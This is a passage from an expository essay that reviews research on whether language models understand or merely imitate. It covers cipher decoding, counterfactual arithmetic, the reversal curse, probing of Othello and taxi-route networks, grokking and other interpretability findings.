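which is a probability of about 0.72. If the message had really said "changed", the odds in favour of the right word would have been 950 to 1. With likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, the wrong word's probability falls to about 0.05. So the gap between likely and unlikely answers should shrink as decoding becomes more reliable, but some of it should remain until decoding is perfect.

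People do something similar when they read a smudged postcard, and it usually helps them. In the experiment, though, the coded text was clear, and the uncertainty came from the model. The mistake shows that GPT-4's decoding was unreliable, but not that GPT-4 had no way of decoding, since six of the seven letters in "changed" are right.

For a model with no decoding method, every sentence would fit the code about equally well, so the model would fall back on its prior. GPT-4 also seemed to do this sometimes. When the researchers gave it a sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

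### Common and rare versions of a task

The Hamlet answer came from a rare cipher. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 possible shifts and found that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three common shifts but under 3 percent with any other shift. This looks more like knowing three conversion tables than knowing how to shift letters. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, but it was also most accurate at 13.

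In arithmetic, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 also did much better at calculating (9/5)*x* + 32 than (7/5)*x* + 31. The second formula is no harder but has no particular use, while the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text contains many examples of its results. All five models in the study sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order, which the researchers estimate is 150 times rarer online.

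The researchers claim only that some versions are harder for language models than others, and explicitly not that the models can't do the hard ones. In most tests, the model had to answer straight away. GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers rose when it wrote out its steps, but both gaps remained. The researchers also noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs did much better.

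### Later models on the same ciphers

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards correct answers instead of likely ones, but it did not remove these effects in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on that model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92 percent of the sentences in the most probable group and 47 percent in the least probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between the two groups was still large.

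Task rarity had a much weaker effect. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100 percent of the time and from the second letters 99.9 percent of the time, although it used far more tokens for the second kind. Some differences came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but it decoded less likely sentences better with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may remain because the model still favours probable text as it writes each step, or because it favours lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

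In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the bias appears only in the final answer. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, had to decode the meaningless string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It correctly decoded the letters to "rakibo zlmqwe", but then answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first string with an English word. With a shift of 12, in the best of three test conditions, GPT-4o decoded 36 percent of natural texts exactly and 20 percent of random ones.

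The nearest thing to a rerun on models from 2025 comes from Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, who were testing ways to write instructions. They used seven-letter words and all 25 shifts, with 25 words for each shift. One item was "fkrrvhg", which a shift of 3 turns back into "choosed", a misspelling common enough online for the list. With a short task description and a request for step-by-step reasoning, the models got these shares right:

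| Model | Words decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting | 98.4% |

o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, can clearly handle the rare shifts, because a model that could handle only the three common ones would score at most 12 percent. But every word came from the most probable group, so the test didn't measure how well o3-mini handles unlikely answers. No one seems to have published a rerun of the part of the experiment with unlikely answers on a reasoning model newer than o1-preview.

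Chen and colleagues also found that o3-mini's score fell from 98.4 to 24.6 percent when a different prompt told it to choose a strategy first. They attribute the fall to answers in the wrong format. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the new prompt had made the model much worse at decoding.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one test, a model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so nine is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the same digits stand for twenty-five and fifty-six, which add up to eighty-one, written 100. The method is still to add the columns and carry, except that a carry now stands for nine instead of ten.

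GPT-4 was almost perfect at arithmetic in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The researchers found similar drops when they asked models to run Python code as if list positions started at 1 instead of 0, or changed the starting squares of chess pieces. They added simpler questions to check whether a model had taken in the new rule, so they could tell failures to apply the rule from failures to notice it. The models often did better than guessing under the new rules, which suggests they had learned something more general than the familiar answers. No rerun of the whole set of tasks on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available.

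McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of their own findings, in which the familiar version of a task is the common one. Their Bayesian account is also a reason to look at which wrong answers a model gives. If it answers 89, it has given the usual answer and ignored the base. If it answers 80, it has used base 9 but forgotten to carry into the second column. Both answers are scored as wrong, but the second requires most of the correct method.

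### Names, numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Because the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt their performance more than changing the names.

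The small drops are weak evidence. If a model gets 90 percent of questions right, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. A drop of that size is what one would expect from a pupil who knows the method but sometimes slips.

The researchers got a clearer result when they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview.

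Models that answered 185 did the arithmetic correctly, so a calculation error doesn't explain why they subtracted the five. Most school problems require every number they give, so a solution that uses the five resembles the typical solution in the training text. A model that had worked out what happens to the kiwis would have no reason to take any away. The kiwi problem is therefore better evidence of reliance on familiar patterns than the problems with changed names or numbers. Comparable reruns on the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, so we can't assume that those models still make this mistake.

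### Facts learned in one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a different kind of gap in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, it was right 79 percent of the time. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they named the parent and asked for the celebrity, it was right only 33 percent of the time.

Web text mentions Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so this comparison doesn't show what causes the difference. The researchers therefore trained models on invented facts, always stated in one order, such as a name followed by a description. When given the description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

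The training objective makes it less surprising that models can fail to reverse a fact they learned in training. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to make her name more probable after his, but not to make his more probable after hers. The same models can usually reverse a fact that is in their prompt, so the problem is in retrieving what they learned in training. It doesn't show that they fail to understand "is".

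This failure counts against a model having a single representation of Pfeiffer that it can reach from any description, which is Beckmann and Queloz's lowest tier of understanding. People also recall things better in the order they learned them, such as the alphabet, but most people who learn that Anna is Ben's mother can say whose mother Anna is. Engineers later reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. Nobody seems to have rerun the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026, and a chatbot that can search the web might pass it without having overcome the problem.

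### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, can use the concepts they define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the error when asked whether the word rhymed.

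The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time. The researchers measured how often the models failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 each for producing and editing examples. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no decisions wrong, so 0.55 means that about 27 percent of those answers were wrong.

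The title of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Like Mitchell and Krakauer, Mancoridis and colleagues doubt that tests designed for people show whether a model understands. A teacher can often infer from a good definition that a student will recognise an example, because few students would learn one without the other. A model may have read the definition thousands of times, so it might repeat it correctly without being able to recognise an example.

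The model may also have failed to rhyme because it favours probable text, and so chose a word that fit the sentence over one that fit the rhyme scheme. When asked about the rhyme afterwards, it no longer has to write the line, so it can answer correctly. This is the same conflict as in the ciphers, and it suggests that the model had learned the rule but didn't apply it when choosing the word. The explanation fits the yes-or-no mistakes less well, because those answers don't require a line that sounds natural. A rerun of this study on models from 2026 is hard to find.

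### Rules for invented languages

All these experiments look for failures when familiar answers are wrong. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models could ever follow the rules of invented languages, which they wrote so that correct answers would look nothing like ordinary text. They were testing a strong version of the parrot claim, which holds that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does.

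They used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without written reasoning. Each of these five setups produced 50 outputs for each of seven prompts, or 1,750 in all. The prompts belonged to three families.

The first family of prompts tested whether models merely repeat what is in the prompt. One prompt asked for an ordinary story of about 20 sentences. Another listed rare letter pairs, such as QT and ZX, but still asked for a story in ordinary English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0 percent of all letter pairs in the first case, 0.2 percent in the second and 57 percent in the third. So listing the pairs in the prompt increased their use slightly, but telling the model to use them increased it far more.

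In the second family, every clause needed an extra verb ending in "-qw" that added nothing to the meaning, as in "the baker opened sang-qw the shop". One version of the prompt only described the extra verb as irrelevant, and the other specified that it should feel random. All five models chose less closely related pairs of verbs under the second version. This goes against a strong tendency in English for nearby verbs to be related.

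The third family of tasks required translation. In one task, language A marks the past tense with "-qw" and puts the verb last. Language B marks the past with "-jx", puts the verb before the object, and uses "-qw" for the future. Language B also names relatives in an unusual way. "Vf" means he, "px" means she and "mqi" means before, so John's grandfather is "vfmqimqiJohn", or he-before-before-John. The model had to translate two sentences from A in which Mary speaks to her mother and her mother smiles. The correct answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." A model that copied the "-qw" endings from the prompt would put both sentences in the future tense.

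A second translation task replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure of similarity to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's median score was 0.65 with written reasoning, while GPT-4o's was 0.06 and OLMo's and Llama's were 0. Qwen sometimes matched the key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text and didn't find the answers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain Qwen's results.

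### How much an existence claim shows

The claim that models can only follow surface patterns is universal, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it. Qwen's exact translations are good candidates because they would have been very hard to produce without using what the rules said. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only this. They don't say how often models follow rules in general, or that models reason or understand as people do. They also can't tell whether a failed output means the model didn't grasp the rule or couldn't write the answer.

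Their conclusion is less secure for base models, because the evidence from Llama, the only one they tested, was the weakest. In the story test, Llama's use of rare pairs did not differ reliably between when it was told to use them and when it only saw them. It did better than random strings on the first translation task, but a model could do that by copying "Mary" and a few word stems from the prompt. Its median score was 0 on the second task, which ruled out copying. The clearest successes came from models with further training, and Margaret Mitchell already excludes such models from her definition of a stochastic parrot.

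The study has other limits. It is the first of two planned parts. The researchers edited some outputs before scoring them, although they usually found the same pattern in the unedited text, and they repeated one of the prompt wordings by mistake. The paper is from 2026, but its models are older, so it doesn't measure what the strongest current systems can do with invented languages.

The results also fit the cipher experiments. The models did worst where they couldn't use familiar letters and words in familiar ways. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can follow the meaning of an instruction but repeatedly depart from it in favor of probable text. They think a model may have learned the right abstraction without that abstraction controlling its output.

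### Familiar content helps people too

Before treating these failures as a sign of imitation, we should check whether people fail in the same way. In 1966, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a test with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

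The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. About one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version in which the rule was that if a person is drinking beer, that person must be over 19. The cards showed beer, a soft drink, and ages above and below the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer card and the underage card. The two problems have the same logical form, but we wouldn't conclude that the students understood "if" only when the rule was about drinking.

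In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and language models on this test and two other kinds of reasoning problem. One was the syllogism, where people are more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion is false, as in "All birds can swim, sparrows are birds, so sparrows can swim." The researchers found that models, like people, reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with what is normally true. This content effect alone can't show that a system only imitates text, unless people also only imitate text.

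The comparison has limits. Familiar content may change how people interpret a problem as well as how well they reason about it. Some psychologists think people are especially good at noticing when somebody breaks a social rule. That would explain the beer result without assuming that familiarity helps in general. A language model could show the same pattern of accuracy because its training text included many discussions of underage drinking.

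People also make something like the kiwi mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an age. They understood what a goat was, but they had learned what answers to school problems usually look like, and they followed that pattern where it made no sense.

McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their ciphers. They cite evidence that people read likely sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised, but suspect that people depend less on probability than models do. That is plausible, because someone who has learned to count letters back can do it for any shift, given paper and enough time. But a fair comparison would have people decode shuffled sentences, first under time pressure and then with as much time as they like.

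### Which failures would tell imitation from imperfect understanding?

A drop in accuracy when a familiar problem is changed could occur in a system that has only stored cases or in one that has an unreliable method. The two systems' accuracy would change differently as conditions improved, and they would make different kinds of mistakes.

In the cipher example, a system with three memorised tables would get better at common shifts but stay near zero on the rest until somebody supplied more tables. A system with a general but unreliable method would improve on all 25 shifts, and the gap between its accuracy on likely and unlikely answers would close as the method became reliable. GPT-4 resembled the system with tables when it answered directly. o3-mini scored 98.4 percent across all shifts, which fits a general method much better, at least for likely words.

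Message length provides another test. If a model decodes letter by letter and its errors are independent, LeCun's calculation for long tasks also gives its chance of decoding a whole message correctly. GPT-4o got 79.5 percent of seven-letter words right, which would imply an accuracy of 0.795^(1/7), or about 0.968, per letter. It should then get about 19 percent of 50-letter messages completely right, and o3-mini, with 98.4 percent on the seven-letter words, should get about 89 percent. These figures should hold for nonsense as well as for ordinary sentences. If accuracy is much higher on sentences, the model is relying on what usually comes next to fill in letters it hasn't decoded.

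Wrong answers would also help show whether a model is using a method. If most of them came from miscounting and few were well-known sentences, that would be evidence of a method. Chen and colleagues noticed that at a shift of 10, GPT-4o often confused the positions of "s" and "t", the 19th and 20th letters. Someone counting along the alphabet could easily make that mistake, but it wouldn't explain the Hamlet speech. "Ranker" instead of "rakibo" shows both method and habit, since the model decoded the word correctly but its habit of writing English words spoiled the answer.

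A system that has most of a method should improve when it writes out the steps or sees one worked example, including on new cases of the same kind. A system with only stored cases should improve mainly where the help resembles something it has stored. Some models can reverse a fact given in their prompt but not one learned in training, so it is worth checking which kinds of help work.

Any fixed test becomes less informative once developers know about it. There are only 25 shifts, so a developer could train a model on all of them, and a perfect score would no longer show that the model had a general method. A harder version could shift each letter of a seven-letter word by its own amount, from 0 to 25 places. That gives about 8 billion combinations (26⁷), and the instructions would still fit in one sentence. Success on a random sample of these, with nonsense words as answers, would be strong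 evidence that the model follows a rule. It would not show how the model does so, which researchers can study by probing its internal states.

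## Do models store cases or represent situations?

A network's internal states are long lists of numbers, which anyone with a copy of the network can record and change. Finding out what the numbers stand for is harder. Small networks that learn a game or a city's streets make this easier, because researchers know exactly which situation each text describes.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that learns to extract a fact from a network's internal states. Suppose a researcher gives a network thousands of short stories in which a cup ends up in either the kitchen or the garden, and records the network's internal state at the end of each story. The researcher trains the probe on most of these records, then uses the rest to test whether it can predict where the cup is. If it predicts correctly 98 percent of the time, the states carry information about the cup's location.

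This alone proves little. The location is already in the story, and the network computes its states from the story, so a powerful probe could work out the location by itself. Even a network with random parameters preserves much of its input, so researchers also train the same probe on an untrained network and compare the results. The network also might never use the location, even if its states encode it.

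Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by intervening on it. They leave the story unchanged, alter the state until the probe's output changes from "kitchen" to "garden", and let the model finish its calculation. If the model then writes that Ana finds the cup in the garden, the state helped determine the answer.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello-GPT, a small network they trained on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The transcripts contain only the names of squares, such as "C5", so the network never received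 the board, the rules or the colours.

A move can change squares that it doesn't name. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between the new disc and the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and the legal moves depend on the current colours.

After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most likely next move in new games was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't simply memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent on sequences that were not in its training data.

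Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Type of probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the numbers) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (a small network of its own) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

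Othello-GPT must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board, because the same kind of nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network. Without that comparison, the need for a nonlinear probe would suggest that the probe might have worked out the board itself.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed more of the doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studied the same network. They found that a linear probe does read the board well if it tests for discs that belong to the player about to move, rather than for black discs. If the network records discs this way, the same signal means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a weighted sum has no consistent signal for black discs.

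Li and colleagues edited the network's internal state until the probe reported one disc in the other colour. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because the later layers partly restored the true board from the moves. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The average was 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. No stored game contains such a board, so the network must have computed its moves from the squares.

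In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### The taxi and the impossible map

Networks trained on taxi routes seemed to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and trained networks on routes through it. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random walks.

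The network trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route between new pairs of start and destination 97 percent of the time. But Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column stays legal until it is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

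The researchers' own test compares two partial routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so any directions that can follow one can also follow the other. A true map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate produced a much better map.

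Detours hurt practical performance the most. Without them, 99 percent of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 69 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to 8 percent when the chance was 10 percent. Shortest routes contain no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, just as recordings of good racing drivers contain few examples of what to do at the edge of the track.

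Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reported a good map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, when the taxi was there, the researchers could detect it from the network's internal states at least nine times in ten. To change the taxi's position, they replaced the internal pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network made the right move from the new position 93 percent of the time. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, it did so 8 percent of the time. The network also had a state that encoded the direction of the destination, and changing that state steered the taxi.

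They trace the illegal moves to how the network stores the intersections. It fits the patterns for more than 4,500 of them into a small part of its internal state, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it, and the network makes a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because those with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. The signal was weakest late in long rides that were still far from their destination. These situations made up 0.1 percent of those in training but 5.4 percent of those in one test.

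The theorems on causal models imply that an agent that does well under every change must have a causal model, but they don't imply that an agent that fails lacks one. The random-walk network, for example, has a map but still fails. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success under heavy detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal probably explains only some of the failures.

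The other two networks did poorly on the same test. Only 12.7 percent of intersections met the nine-in-ten standard in the network trained on shortest routes, and only 17.1 percent did in the one trained on slightly varied routes. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about those two networks but too pessimistic about the third. They found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random legal games coped with detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

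This is a problem for the idea of learning by imitating good human work, because experts avoid most of the situations that would reveal how the board or the city is arranged. The comparison is imperfect, since there were also many more random games and walks than expert ones. But a network of the same size trained on the 31 million varied routes, about a third as many as the random walks, still produced a poor map.

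### Orbits without gravity

A network can also represent something general and still miss the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

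*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't involve distance at all.

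The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't require the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler would have failed this test too, since he described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, but an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. The network's failure doesn't show that it had memorised orbits, because it predicted orbits it had never seen.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network's design had hindered it. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and neighbouring tokens started training no more alike than distant ones. By the end, the tokens lined up only roughly with real positions, so the network had no accurate distances from which to calculate a force. When Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make small errors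 less damaging, their network represented ellipses.

When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it represented forces. Over a short interval *h*, a planet moves approximately according to

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + *h*² × acceleration

If a planet moving along a line was at 10 and is now at 12, it will next reach 14 if no force acts on it, and any shortfall is due to the sun's pull. With a long record of past positions, the network could continue the curve, but with a very short one it had to estimate the pull. In both cases it was learning to predict the next position. The researchers knew which law they were looking for, so their success doesn't show a developer how to choose a design when nobody knows the law.

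### Partial rules in arithmetic

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do arithmetic and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", which falls between a table of stored sums and a general method for adding. Individual units in the network respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and each makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello rely on rules of thumb, rather than on the state of the board, when they learn new tasks. They cite the arithmetic result, along with a similar one for Othello, as support.

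A model can combine partial rules to produce an answer it never stored. Suppose it has one rule that places 58 + 67 between 120 and 129, and another that makes the sum of numbers ending in 8 and 7 end in 5. Together they give 125, even if that sum never appeared in training. The model has to learn only 100 pairs of last digits, instead of 10,000 whole sums. But if the rule for size is slightly off, the answer may be 115 or 135. Such a model would be right on most new sums, and many of its wrong answers would be off by a multiple of ten. It would do worse on longer numbers, because it has no size rules for them.

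### From memorising to a method

Some networks first memorise examples and later learn a general method. The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7, because the hand passes 113 and starts again. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. When researchers train a small network on about 30 percent of them, it soon gets all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, as a lookup table of those sums would. Much later in training, it starts to get the others right as well, which researchers call grokking.

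Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out the network's method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It then combines the two angles *A* and *B* using rules from trigonometry such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the combined position. The right answer scores 1. On a hand that goes round once in 113 hours, the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds. On a hand that turns 40 times as fast, the neighbouring answer is about 127 degrees away and scores −0.61. Only the right answer scores 1 on every hand, so it has the highest total when the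 network adds the scores.

Because the researchers knew the method, they could track the change inside the network. They removed the parts of the calculation that use the angles and checked how much worse the network did on its training sums. They also removed everything except those parts and checked whether the network could still answer new sums. Both measurements began to change well before the network's ordinary score on new sums did. The method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came when the memorised answers faded. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks usually become simpler inside at this point, since one compact method replaces many stored examples.

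For a long stretch of training, then, one network contained both a table and a method, but its ordinary test score reflected only the table. It is less clear whether language models go through the same change. The small network was trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, with a penalty on large parameters that favours a compact method over a table. A language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times, and few subjects reduce to one formula.

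### What language models represent and what they write

Language models sometimes represent a distinction that their predictions don't reflect. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used sentences about four kinds of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is common, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is nonsensical.

The researchers ran pairs of such sentences through a model, subtracted the internal state for one sentence from the state for the other, and averaged the differences. The average is a direction in the model's internal states, for example from improbable to impossible. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model gave to the sentences, and often much better.

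The probabilities were misleading when a nonsensical sentence contained related words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but "research" and "microscope" often appear together. A traveller could fund research, though the words are less closely related. In such pairs, the probabilities systematically favoured the nonsensical sentence, while the internal directions picked the plausible one. This fits *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), by James Michaelov and colleagues, which found that models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

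Lepori and colleagues also compared the models with people. They used the internal directions in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to estimate how many people would call an event possible, then did the same with the model's sentence probabilities:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for ..." | People who said it was possible | Estimate from internal directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
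|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence probabilities barely distinguish five hours from five years. The internal directions do, although they are too generous about the five years.

The evidence that the models use these directions is preliminary. When researchers pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "impossible", its suggestions for measuring furniture changed from a tape measure and a ruler to a telescope and a microscope. The result is encouraging, but a strong push in almost any direction might produce odd text. The edits to the Othello board were a stricter test, because each edit was expected to produce a specific set of moves.

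*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that some representations serve many tasks, while most of a model's work does not use them. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding internal states that are ready to be put into words. The lens measures how a change in each state affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place the resulting set of states, called the J-space, in a band of the model's middle layers.

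The summary *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* gives the example of France. Once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities, a loss that its grammar would not reveal. The lens selects J-space states for their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect what the model writes. The blocking experiment is more informative because it separates fluent text and simple recall from tasks that need a flexible representation.

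### How a mixture can be both competent and fragile

Memorised cases, partial rules and general representations can exist in one model, and they can compete for the same answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 familiar problems from memory, with 99 percent accuracy, and the other 30 by a general method that is right 80 percent of the time. Its score is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.93

Now suppose someone rewords the problems. If the model no longer recalled any memorised answers, it would use its method on every problem and score 80 percent. But if 30 of the new problems still look enough like old ones to trigger a memorised answer that is now wrong, the model uses its method on only the other 70, and its score falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. An observer who saw only the fall from 93 to 56 might conclude that the model had no method, even though the method works as well as before.

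Something like this could explain why some models subtracted the smaller kiwis in the problem about Oliver. It would also explain why writing out the steps often helps, since a memorised final answer is less likely to match an intermediate step.

Failures that look alike can therefore need different remedies. The taxi network trained on shortest routes needed other data, because it had hardly any map. The random-walk network had a map but needed a stronger signal for its position. A model that represents the microscope sentence as nonsense but still assigns it a high probability likely needs training that gives the representation more influence over the output. A developer can't tell from a benchmark score which of these problems a model has.

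It also matters how often each mechanism controls the answer in ordinary use. Researchers can test the small networks on nearly every intersection or every sum, but nobody can list all the situations that a chatbot might have to represent. Finding a general mechanism on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles other tasks.

### Is this understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings justify speaking of three tiers of understanding in language models: concepts, facts and principles. Their prediction that higher mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones has held up well. Whether these mechanisms amount to understanding depends partly on how strict the tests are.

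Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers found a state in the model that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held this state at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the state to produce its output. The experiment shows that the state can affect the output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence of how the model normally uses it. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge a debate about whether the tool that found the state reliably identifies a model's own features.

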